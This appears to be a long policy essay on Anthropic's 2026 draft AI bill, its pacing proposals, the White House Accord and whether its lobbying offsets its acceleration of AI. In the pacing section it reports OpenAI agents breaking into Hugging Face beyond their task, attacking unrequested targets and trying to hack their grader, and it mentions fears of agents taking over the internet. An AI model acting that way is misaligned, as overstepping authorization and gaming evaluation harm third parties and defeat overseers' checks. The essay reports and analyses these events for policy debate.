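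Existing law, including the three state laws on frontier AI, contains no power designed for this. But a state attorney general could ask a court for an injunction under general state law, and the federal government can use export controls. In the summer of 2026, federal officials used those controls to shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, after what Politico called a "whirlwind series of phone calls" with company executives. The draft would remove the state-court option and, as worded, prevent officials from suspending a model as they did that summer.

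Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. That claim is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on suspension by any other "department, agency, or officer". Perhaps Anthropic meant to distinguish suspending a model from restricting its export, but the two had had much the same effect on the company's own models.

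Calvin is probably right, though nobody knows how much would be lost, because no state has tried to get a frontier model suspended under general law. The loss of future state laws matters more. Under the draft, California could never again pass a ban like SB 1047's on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, at least not one that a court could enforce by suspending a model.

Calvin also objected that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm to the public from leaving it available. A judge would be unlikely to ignore the harm to the public, since Commerce has to prove it to win. But the one-sided instruction makes it easier for a judge to refuse an order even after finding an imminent risk of mass death.

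Cimino said Anthropic was trying to strike a reasonable balance between letting courts act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and guarding such a substantial power against abuse. He conceded that the power would be useless if the bar were so high that the government never met it.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Even the workplace law lets the government get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down at once and defend the decision in court soon after. He noted that the government could already do this in practice, as it had shown with Anthropic's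 Fable 5, but only in an improvised way that had damaged relations with allies.

Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, because a federal court had found that the government retaliated against it and the summer's export restrictions followed no settled procedure. Hashim accepted that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company, but he and Mowshowitz both thought it had put its own protection first. I see no good reason for leaving out the temporary block that Anthropic itself suggested in June. It would have dealt with both dangers, because officials could have acted in time but would have needed a judge's approval to keep a model suspended.

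### The harm threshold

Critics also thought the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage was too high. Under it, a model that would probably help someone kill 40 people could stay on the market. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several leading developers hacked or probed websites and platforms, but according to Politico, none of the incidents reported by then appeared to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. TechCrunch remarked that the risks in the draft were quite different from the incidents that worried the industry most.

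Cimino pointed out that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law. He added that it would not excuse companies from liability and agreed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

California's SB 53 is a poor defence of Anthropic's thresholds. In SB 53, the figures determine which risks a developer must address in its safety plan. Anthropic used almost the same figures to determine when the government may intervene, and it replaced SB 53's "material" risk with an "imminent" one. A high threshold does more harm in a law about stopping models, because the government can't act on dangers below it. Under a disclosure law, a developer that plans for large disasters will often prevent smaller ones too.

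Mowshowitz thought the figures had always been a political compromise between safety advocates and industry. He believed the balance of power had since shifted towards the advocates, so Anthropic did not need to keep offering the old terms.

### Evaluators and their customers

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had earlier criticised the moratorium, argued that without licensing, auditors would "inevitably compete" to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The ban on payments that depend on the results would not prevent this. An evaluator that reports a serious risk still gets paid for that assessment, but the developer can hire someone else next time, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient.

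A weak evaluator would do more damage under the draft than under most audit laws. Mowshowitz observed that the developer's chosen evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If the evaluator missed a danger, Commerce might never learn enough to file a petition.

Anthropic had described this problem clearly in June, when it proposed ratings, random assignment and pooled funding. Cimino addressed only part of it in his reply, saying Anthropic would make it clearer that states could keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. That would help if a large state set good standards, but it is an odd remedy for a federal bill that could have set standards itself.

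### State law and later changes

The draft would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, as would FRONTIER, which many safety advocates preferred. Critics were harsher on Anthropic because it had promised to accept such preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal law.

The draft also conflicted with Anthropic's advocacy in the states. It would have overridden state rules on third-party evaluation, probably including the Illinois audits Anthropic had helped shape and the Massachusetts reviews it supported. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations had told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing stronger safety laws.

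Cimino replied that preemption is common in American law, citing nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He said it should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the draft already resolved ambiguities in favour of the states. Some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left state regulation untouched, so Anthropic had to offer them something. But he admitted that the draft's language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Besides standards for evaluators, he wanted states to be able to regulate a company's capacity to shut down its models.

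The political point is fair, since FRONTIER's sponsors had made the same concession. But the two examples help the critics more, because in both cases states lost power to federal agencies that can refuse permission. Those agencies license nuclear reactors before they operate and approve high-risk medical devices before companies sell them. Anthropic's draft would shift the states' power over AI to a department that could only ask a judge to intervene.

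Hashim's last major objection was that the draft could not adapt. Commerce would never have been able to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden as well, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve. Anthropic's framework had called for an agency to review every year which developers the law covered and to update the guidance through rulemaking. Anthropic's chief executive had also just written an essay about how slowly Congress moves.

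Cimino suggested later proposals would deal with some of these problems. He said some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. That explains why the draft left out pacing, but not why it left out rulemaking, which had been in the framework since June.

### The retreat from the draft

Anthropic's account of the draft changed quickly. When Politico published it, a spokesperson said that it represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework and that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company soon found itself on the defensive. Within days, Cimino described the text as a translation of the framework. He said that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few offices because they had asked to see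 its ideas in legislative form, and that it did not include everything the company wanted.

Mowshowitz did not think this excused much. When a company circulates a bill, lawmakers will treat the text as its request and as a starting point for compromise. The risk is greater with Anthropic because it is the developer best known for supporting regulation. If it asks for a weak power to block models, a legislator who wants a strong one looks extreme.

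There is no sign that the draft has had this effect on FRONTIER. Politico did not report that any member of Congress planned to introduce the draft. Anthropic may have had more influence on the Senate bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that the three senators were close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, which would have made the bill stricter, but objected to giving Commerce a continuing power to seek injunctions.

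If Punchbowl's anonymous sources are right, their account is strong evidence that senators listen to Anthropic. It is much less clear whether the delay reduced the risk from AI. Some safety groups and Senator Cantwell also opposed the bill as it stood, but for a different reason. They wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

In early December Amodei conceded some of the criticism in the long post on X where he also defended Anthropic's record on state laws. According to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic should not have put the document in a form that looked like a complete bill, and that the preemption provisions were too broad. He denied that the company had given up on stricter regulation. He now said federal rules should serve mainly as a floor. He also promised that Anthropic would support the five-part proposal he had published on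 30 November.

No revised text was public by the time of Amodei's post. He said Anthropic would support state and federal bills that fit its principles or try to amend existing ones, so it may never produce another complete bill of its own. Any changes it proposes will probably go to the new Congress, which may be more willing to regulate AI, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

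## Anthropic's proposals to slow AI development, September to December 2026

In September 2026, while senators were still negotiating a federal AI bill, Amodei began to argue that AI companies should slow down. Critics say Anthropic brought dangerous AI closer. A transparency law makes up for that only indirectly, because someone has to judge how many months of acceleration a published safety plan offsets. A slowdown would make up for it directly by delaying dangerous AI. If Anthropic brought dangerous models forward by six months and its advocacy then delayed them by a year, they would arrive six months later than they would have without the company.

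A slowdown works only if the whole field takes part. A company that delays its own model while its rivals carry on may lose customers without changing when dangerous AI arrives.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Amodei gave two other reasons for writing.

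Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation. He said this process was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over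 the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, since milder ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Campaigners had already called for a pause in an open letter in 2023. Amodei wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong.

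If he is right, the offset argument becomes stronger, because Anthropic would have used up time when safety researchers could learn little and would now be trying to win back time when they can learn a lot. But safety research is only one use of time. Amodei also wrote that society should have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public debate is surely good. That was also true in 2023, and lawmakers who need several years to pass a law would have benefited from starting early.

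### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from a third-party evaluator ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and helps to assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei suggested METR, a research group that tests frontier models.
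2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei wanted to keep export controls on China in the meantime.

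The evaluators matter to the other two steps because no company has much reason to slow down if its rivals might be cheating. An outside evaluator who works at a company every day can see whether a training run has started, which someone who tests only finished models may not learn until months later.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and he wanted evaluators to confirm that they had. He said this pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

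### The five principles for a law

The sequel appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

Anthropic's June framework already included risk assessments, testing and audits, and state laws cover parts of them. The most original proposal was the speed limit, which would require a developer to wait for a fixed period before using a new frontier model to make later frontier models more capable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported Amodei as saying that models could not yet build their successors without human help but might be able to soon.

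He also wanted victims to keep their existing right to sue, and thought a company that fails to take reasonable care should be responsible for its share of the harm, even if it has obeyed every AI law. But he disagreed that liability is enough by itself. This is a clear change from Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047, which relied on liability after a disaster instead of state standards.

Amodei called the proposal an early outline, and it is far from a bill. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the bills he asked Congress to pass were MATCH, OVERWATCH and one on chip security. All three concern chips and China. Anthropic's leaked draft bill from October had also left out pacing.

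### What Anthropic has promised, what it is trying and what it recommends

| Measure | What Anthropic does now | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Publishes a safety plan and reports, as California law requires | A federal duty |
| Testing and auditing | Tests its models; Illinois will require outside audits from 2028 | A federal duty |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised in September, begun by November | The same for every frontier developer |
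| Wait before a new model helps to build later ones | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing | Delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks | Limits on the whole industry |

The risk assessment measures are the only ones in the middle column that are legal duties today. Anthropic's firmest voluntary commitment is the one on embedded evaluators, because Amodei did not make it depend on what other companies did and the company had started work with the evaluators by November, though it could still end the arrangement.

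The 14-day wait and the training delay are closer to trials. Amodei called the company's voluntary actions first steps that he hoped to formalise over time, and said the wait might become longer. All the measures that would bind Anthropic's competitors are still only recommendations.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, from November to January to improve security and alignment (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

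CNN instead reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in releases alone would do little to slow self-improvement because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, whereas a delay in pretraining postpones the model itself.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much.

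### How much a waiting period would slow AI

The wait limits what a developer's own researchers can do with a new model. They can keep using older models, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them.

Suppose the new model would make research 20 percent faster. During a 14-day wait, the researchers would do 14 days of work at the old speed instead of the equivalent of 16.8. With the new model, they would then need a little over two days to make up the difference. A 90-day wait would delay them by 15 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be 7 and 45 days.

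| Length of wait | Delay if the new model makes research 20 percent faster | Delay if it doubles the speed | Most rounds of self-improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 4 |

These speeds are only illustrations, but they show why Amodei calls the measure a speed limit. It hardly affects a company whose models give its researchers modest help, but matters most if each model can build a better one within days, because then every round has to wait. A 60- to 90-day wait would give people time to examine each model before it helped to make the next. Anthropic's own rule would allow a new round every two weeks, which is very little time to find out whether a model is hiding something.

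Amodei said even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. BNN Bloomberg took the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to satisfy investors and keep up with its rivals. A reasonable defence is that a company loses ground if it waits alone, while a law would hold every company back equally. Still, Anthropic's example falls well short of what its chief executive thinks safety requires.

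### How other developers responded

The leaders of two rival companies welcomed the September essay. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that human-level AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Gibson reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company was considering slowing its AI development. In December, Mowshowitz also listed OpenAI among the companies that want to pace AI development.

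Amodei's essay may have made it easier for them to say this, since a company head who calls for a slowdown alone risks looking weak to investors. But it was not the only cause. OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. It had good reasons to be careful that were unrelated to Anthropic, because its agents had broken into another company's systems.

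A developer can also easily agree that everyone should slow down, because it doesn't have to act until the others do and can blame them if nothing happens.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the first essay, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

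Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies made four promises. They agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, and to give their safety staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluation, and to have an independent board committee review reports on how well their controls were working.

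None of the four points limits how fast a company can develop AI. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). At the same event, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Amodei said afterwards that AI had "very real risks", but that the companies needed to work together to "win safely".

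Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation that left questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between the companies would reduce the harm.

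A government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is putting the accord into practice. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed the first deadlines with the companies on 3 December. Each company has until 31 December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for minimum standards on internal controls and for the board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

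Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The outside auditors do resemble them, although an auditor who visits occasionally would see much less than someone with an employee's access. The timing and his private dinner with Trump that month make it plausible that he influenced the accord. But the Hugging Face incident had also alarmed Washington, and would have given the president a reason to call in the companies even if Amodei had written nothing. Anthropic probably deserves some credit for the outside checks, but it did not get the slowdown.

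Federal legislation seemed no more likely than before. Trump still opposed it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made the House's earlier AI principles obsolete. The new Congress may be more open to legislation, but it would have very little time to act if Amodei was right about how soon AI agents could take over the internet.

### Whether the leading company should set the pace

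Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, objects to Anthropic choosing the terms of a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them whenever they hinder it.

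Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is unfair, because the September essay asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other developers and the sequel proposed a federal law. The charge of self-interest also fits the speed limit poorly. If AI can build better AI, the company with the best model gains most from using it immediately. That company has often been Anthropic, so a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days could hurt Anthropic more than a rival with a weaker model.

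Karpf's argument about the evaluators is stronger. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires them and can impose huge fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If it paid the evaluators that much, they would depend on the company they were checking, but if they earned a fifth of that for similar work alongside its staff, many would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the result to look like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

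He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. That is a serious weakness in using evaluators to verify a slowdown, because they would be most valuable when the company least wanted them there. Anthropic's June framework proposed a partial remedy, in which evaluators would be assigned at random and paid from a common fund, but this requires a law. Without one, evaluators could still embarrass a company that broke its promises, but only if they were free to publish what they found.

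### Whether the race to the top is worth the race

In the November essay, Amodei restated his "race to the top" argument for Anthropic's existence, adding that it does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He gave recruitment as an example of how good practices spread. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

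He admitted a tension in the strategy, since the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. He thought Anthropic's record justified the strategy because the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz accepts that the recruitment effect is real but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care. His main objection is that Anthropic is running two races, because its own conduct pushes others both to build more powerful AI and to behave more responsibly. Accepting the first race for the sake of the second is worthwhile only if the safety standard at the "top" is good enough, and he thinks Anthropic's is "still woefully inadequate". He also says that Amodei assumes, without really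 arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks of far more capable AI very small. If that assumption is wrong, a faster race towards better practices still ends badly.

Mowshowitz adds that a company can lead on safety from second place. Amodei partly agrees. He writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not ahead. This is a problem for the offset argument, because if a company slightly behind the leaders would have most of the same influence, Anthropic could speed up the field less and give up little. Amodei says the effect would be weaker but doesn't estimate by how much.

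Mowshowitz agrees with much of the policy in the essay. He strongly supports a federal floor that leaves states free to go further, and he thinks liability is necessary but not enough. He objects mostly to what Anthropic does while it waits for legislation.

### A pause by one company or by all

In the November essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and because he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In early December he opposed a pause by Anthropic alone but supported a global one that others could verify. The two statements are compatible if he would welcome a verified pause but doesn't expect one.

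Anthropic had earlier suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, Scientific American reported. All the leading developers would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

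The six-week delay counts at least a little against that, because Anthropic did not wait for anyone else. Mowshowitz took the company's stock market filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and the delay went further than that.

Amodei has conceded that a company at the front speeds up everyone else. If so, a pause by Anthropic would slow its rivals to some degree, because they would have fewer advances to match and those that train on Claude's outputs would have less to copy. This weakens the usual case against pausing alone, which is that rivals would carry on and soon reach the same capabilities. Amodei can't consistently claim that Anthropic's lead can change its rivals' safety practices and also assume that giving up the lead wouldn't affect their speed.

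## Weighing the policy record against the acceleration

Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he doesn't estimate by how much. Judging the offset argument requires at least a rough estimate of that, and some idea of how much influence Anthropic would have had without frontier models.

### How Anthropic sped up AI

Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022. Releasing it might have started the commercial boom in AI some months earlier, so holding it back may have delayed the boom slightly. Any delay ended that November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the boom.

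In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the usual benchmarks. According to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team, worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and so did not see the early years in person. But Amodei's remark in 2022 that Anthropic should not be "racing ahead" fits this account.

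Coding agents probably sped up the field more than chatbots did. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, writes and runs programs with little supervision. OpenAI released a similar tool in April, and Google did in June. AI researchers spend much of their time programming, so a better coding agent helps them build the next model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites Nathan Calvin of Encode, who pointed out that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks.

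Coding also raised Anthropic's revenue, which went from an annual rate of about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That money pays for chips and researchers, and investors in rival companies can see how much they could earn. Calvin also listed an in-house chip design team and $500 billion of deals for computing power. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. His reply is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy but not to the charge of acceleration, because a frontier developer speeds up AI mainly through its ordinary business.

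Anthropic's effect on rivals is the hardest to measure. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and that it sped up Chinese companies because they distil its models. Zarkesh's view is informed by hundreds of conversations with people at other labs and in AI safety during the three months after resigning. But the letter gives no figures, and OpenAI and Google had strong reasons of their own to pursue the same goal.

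### Whether rivals would have got there anyway

Anthropic usually replies that others would have done the same soon after. In February 2026 it dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, June 2026).

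There is good evidence that much of this acceleration would have happened without Anthropic. Google and OpenAI released coding agents within four months of Claude Code, too soon for them to have started from nothing. Anthropic's founders already worked at OpenAI, and would probably have gone on improving its models if they had stayed. Chips were scarce, so other developers would have bought many of those Anthropic used, although over several years large orders also lead chipmakers to produce more. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical post on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead at the crucial moment to be less than a month.

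However, a short lead doesn't prove that the acceleration was small. Suppose two companies would each have needed 12 months to reach some level of capability. A third company enters, all three hurry, and they reach it after 10 months, within a week of one another. The leader is only a week ahead, but the third company's entry has brought the capability forward by two months. How quickly rivals catch up shows how fast they can move under pressure from Anthropic, but nobody has seen how fast they would have moved without it.

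This evidence seems compatible with anything from a few weeks to a year of acceleration. Several years would be hard to believe, because the scaling laws, the chips and most of the researchers would have existed without Anthropic.

### What people without frontier models achieved

As Hashim puts it, the case for building frontier AI to gain influence is that leading on AI "gets you a seat at the table in Washington". But many people have gotten policymakers to listen, and sometimes to pass a law, without building any AI.

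Advocacy groups sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Encode, an advocacy group with no AI models of its own, also joined the criticism that led Anthropic, within days, to promise changes to its leaked draft bill. Most of the ideas in SB 53 came from the experts Governor Newsom appointed after he vetoed SB 1047.

Yoshua Bengio's position is even more like Amodei's. He chairs the International AI Safety Report (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), and in the autumn of 2026 he briefed the United Nations Security Council on that summer's AI incidents. Amodei and Sam Altman spoke there too, and in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio described their speeches as very similar to his. He had the same audience and much the same message without running an AI company. He isn't a pure outsider, though. Governments listen to him largely because he helped invent deep learning,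 and he writes that this work helped bring about the present danger.

Third-party evaluators have a different kind of authority, because they can check what a company says about itself. METR, for example, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains the decision to move to METR. Benton doubts that the public will support limits on AI while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building. But evaluators need a frontier model to test, and usually its developer's permission.

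Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have done more to make the public aware of the danger of AI than all of the company's lobbying. He left in September 2026 after only four months, and his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew when company leaders then called for a slowdown. Amodei's first essay on pacing was one of those calls.

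People believed Coxon because he had worked on frontier models and two senior Anthropic researchers publicly confirmed parts of what he said. His warning therefore depended on somebody building such models, but much less on Anthropic building them, since he had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for caution did help, because it made his departure more surprising.

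Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on 6 September, six days before Amodei's essay, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. By then Anthropic was no longer the only leading developer whose senior staff raised such concerns publicly, so its own advocacy added less.

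### Where a developer's word mattered

Frontier developers have two advantages that these people lack.

AI developers can show lawmakers what a real model does. Anthropic's study of biological weapons gave the Senate concrete findings in 2023, and Representative Trahan said Mythos's capabilities had motivated her to work on a federal bill. An outside evaluator could have run many of the same tests, but only after someone had built the model.

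A developer's consent is also politically useful. When every large developer calls a rule unworkable, a cautious governor or senator has an easy reason to reject it. One developer willing to obey the rule removes that reason. Anthropic did this in the debates over SB 1047, the federal moratorium, SB 53 and the Massachusetts proposal, though there is little sign that its position decided any of them. In Illinois, legislators changed a bill partly to meet Anthropic's concerns.

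The same advantage lets a developer block a law. Amodei says SB 53 had to be weakened until at least one other large company would stay neutral, and disagreements with Anthropic reportedly held up a Senate bill in the autumn of 2026. If lawmakers act only when the industry agrees, a safety-minded company in it is valuable, but mostly because the rest of the industry has so much power.

CA23, who rejects Anthropic's strategy overall, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Amodei goes further, saying the company's efforts to raise standards are "hugely more effective" when it is at the frontier. Calvin criticised Anthropic for the remark, made after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded the company could have handled that better. A developer a few months behind the frontier could still test for dangerous capabilities,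 testify and tell a governor that a rule is feasible.

### The break-even condition

A simple inequality shows what the offset argument requires:

s × Δp × R ≥ A × r

The left side is the risk Anthropic removes through the influence it has because it builds frontier AI, and the right side is the risk it adds by speeding up AI.

- Δp is how much Anthropic raises a law's chance of passing.
- R is how much the law would reduce the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points.
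- s is the share of Anthropic's influence that it owes to being a frontier developer.
- A is the number of months by which Anthropic brought dangerous AI forward.
- r is the risk that each of those months adds, in percentage points.

Only the share s of Anthropic's influence counts, because Anthropic could have had the rest as a research institute or an advocacy group, without speeding up AI.

Nobody knows the true values, so these are invented. Suppose half of Anthropic's influence depends on its frontier status, so s = 0.5. Suppose also that the law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, say from 15 to 13 percent, and that Anthropic brought dangerous AI forward by one month, which added 0.2 points. The right side is then 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

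The two sides of the condition are equal if Anthropic raises the law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. With a 10-point increase, the left side is 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 and the condition fails, while a 30-point increase brings it to 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.3, which is enough for the condition to hold.

The table starts from the successful case and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Influence (left) | Acceleration (right) | Does it hold? |
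|---|---|---|---|
| None (Δp = 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| The law removes 0.5 points of risk instead of 2 | 0.075 | 0.2 | No |
| Only a fifth of the influence depends on frontier status | 0.12 | 0.2 | No |
| Three months of acceleration instead of one | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |
| Each month adds 0.05 points instead of 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | Yes |

Even if Anthropic turned a bill with no chance of passing into one certain to pass, the left side would be 1 point with the original values of s and R, which would make up for at most five months of acceleration. If the law removed 0.2 points of risk, no amount of influence would make up for even one month.

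The strength of the law therefore matters at least as much as Anthropic's skill at getting it passed. SB 53 passed with votes to spare and mostly turned existing practice into law, so Δp and R were probably both small. The Illinois law, which Anthropic helped shape, is a better candidate for a large effect, but its audits test only compliance. A federal power to stop dangerous models could reduce the risk much more, but Congress has not created one. Judging the whole record would mean adding up the left side for every law, including any that Anthropic made worse.

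A law that slows down the whole field is easier to assess. If it delays dangerous AI by D months, it removes D × r points of risk. The monthly risk then appears on both sides and cancels out:

s × Δp × D ≥ A

With s = 0.5 and one month of acceleration, Anthropic's advocacy for a law that delayed dangerous AI by a year would break even if it raised the law's chance of passing by about 17 percentage points. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still accept this comparison if they agree that a month gained later is worth as much as a month lost earlier. Amodei thinks the later months are worth more.

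The monthly risk is otherwise the most disputed number. At 0.2 percentage points a month, a five-year delay would reduce the risk by 12 points, which is near the low end of Amodei's estimate that AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of destroying humanity. He would also object that earlier AI brings earlier benefits. He trained as a biologist and went into AI because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments. Someone who thinks those benefits outweigh the extra risk would conclude that the acceleration did no net harm for Anthropic's advocacy to make up for.

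The condition also leaves out Anthropic's safety research and its example to other companies.

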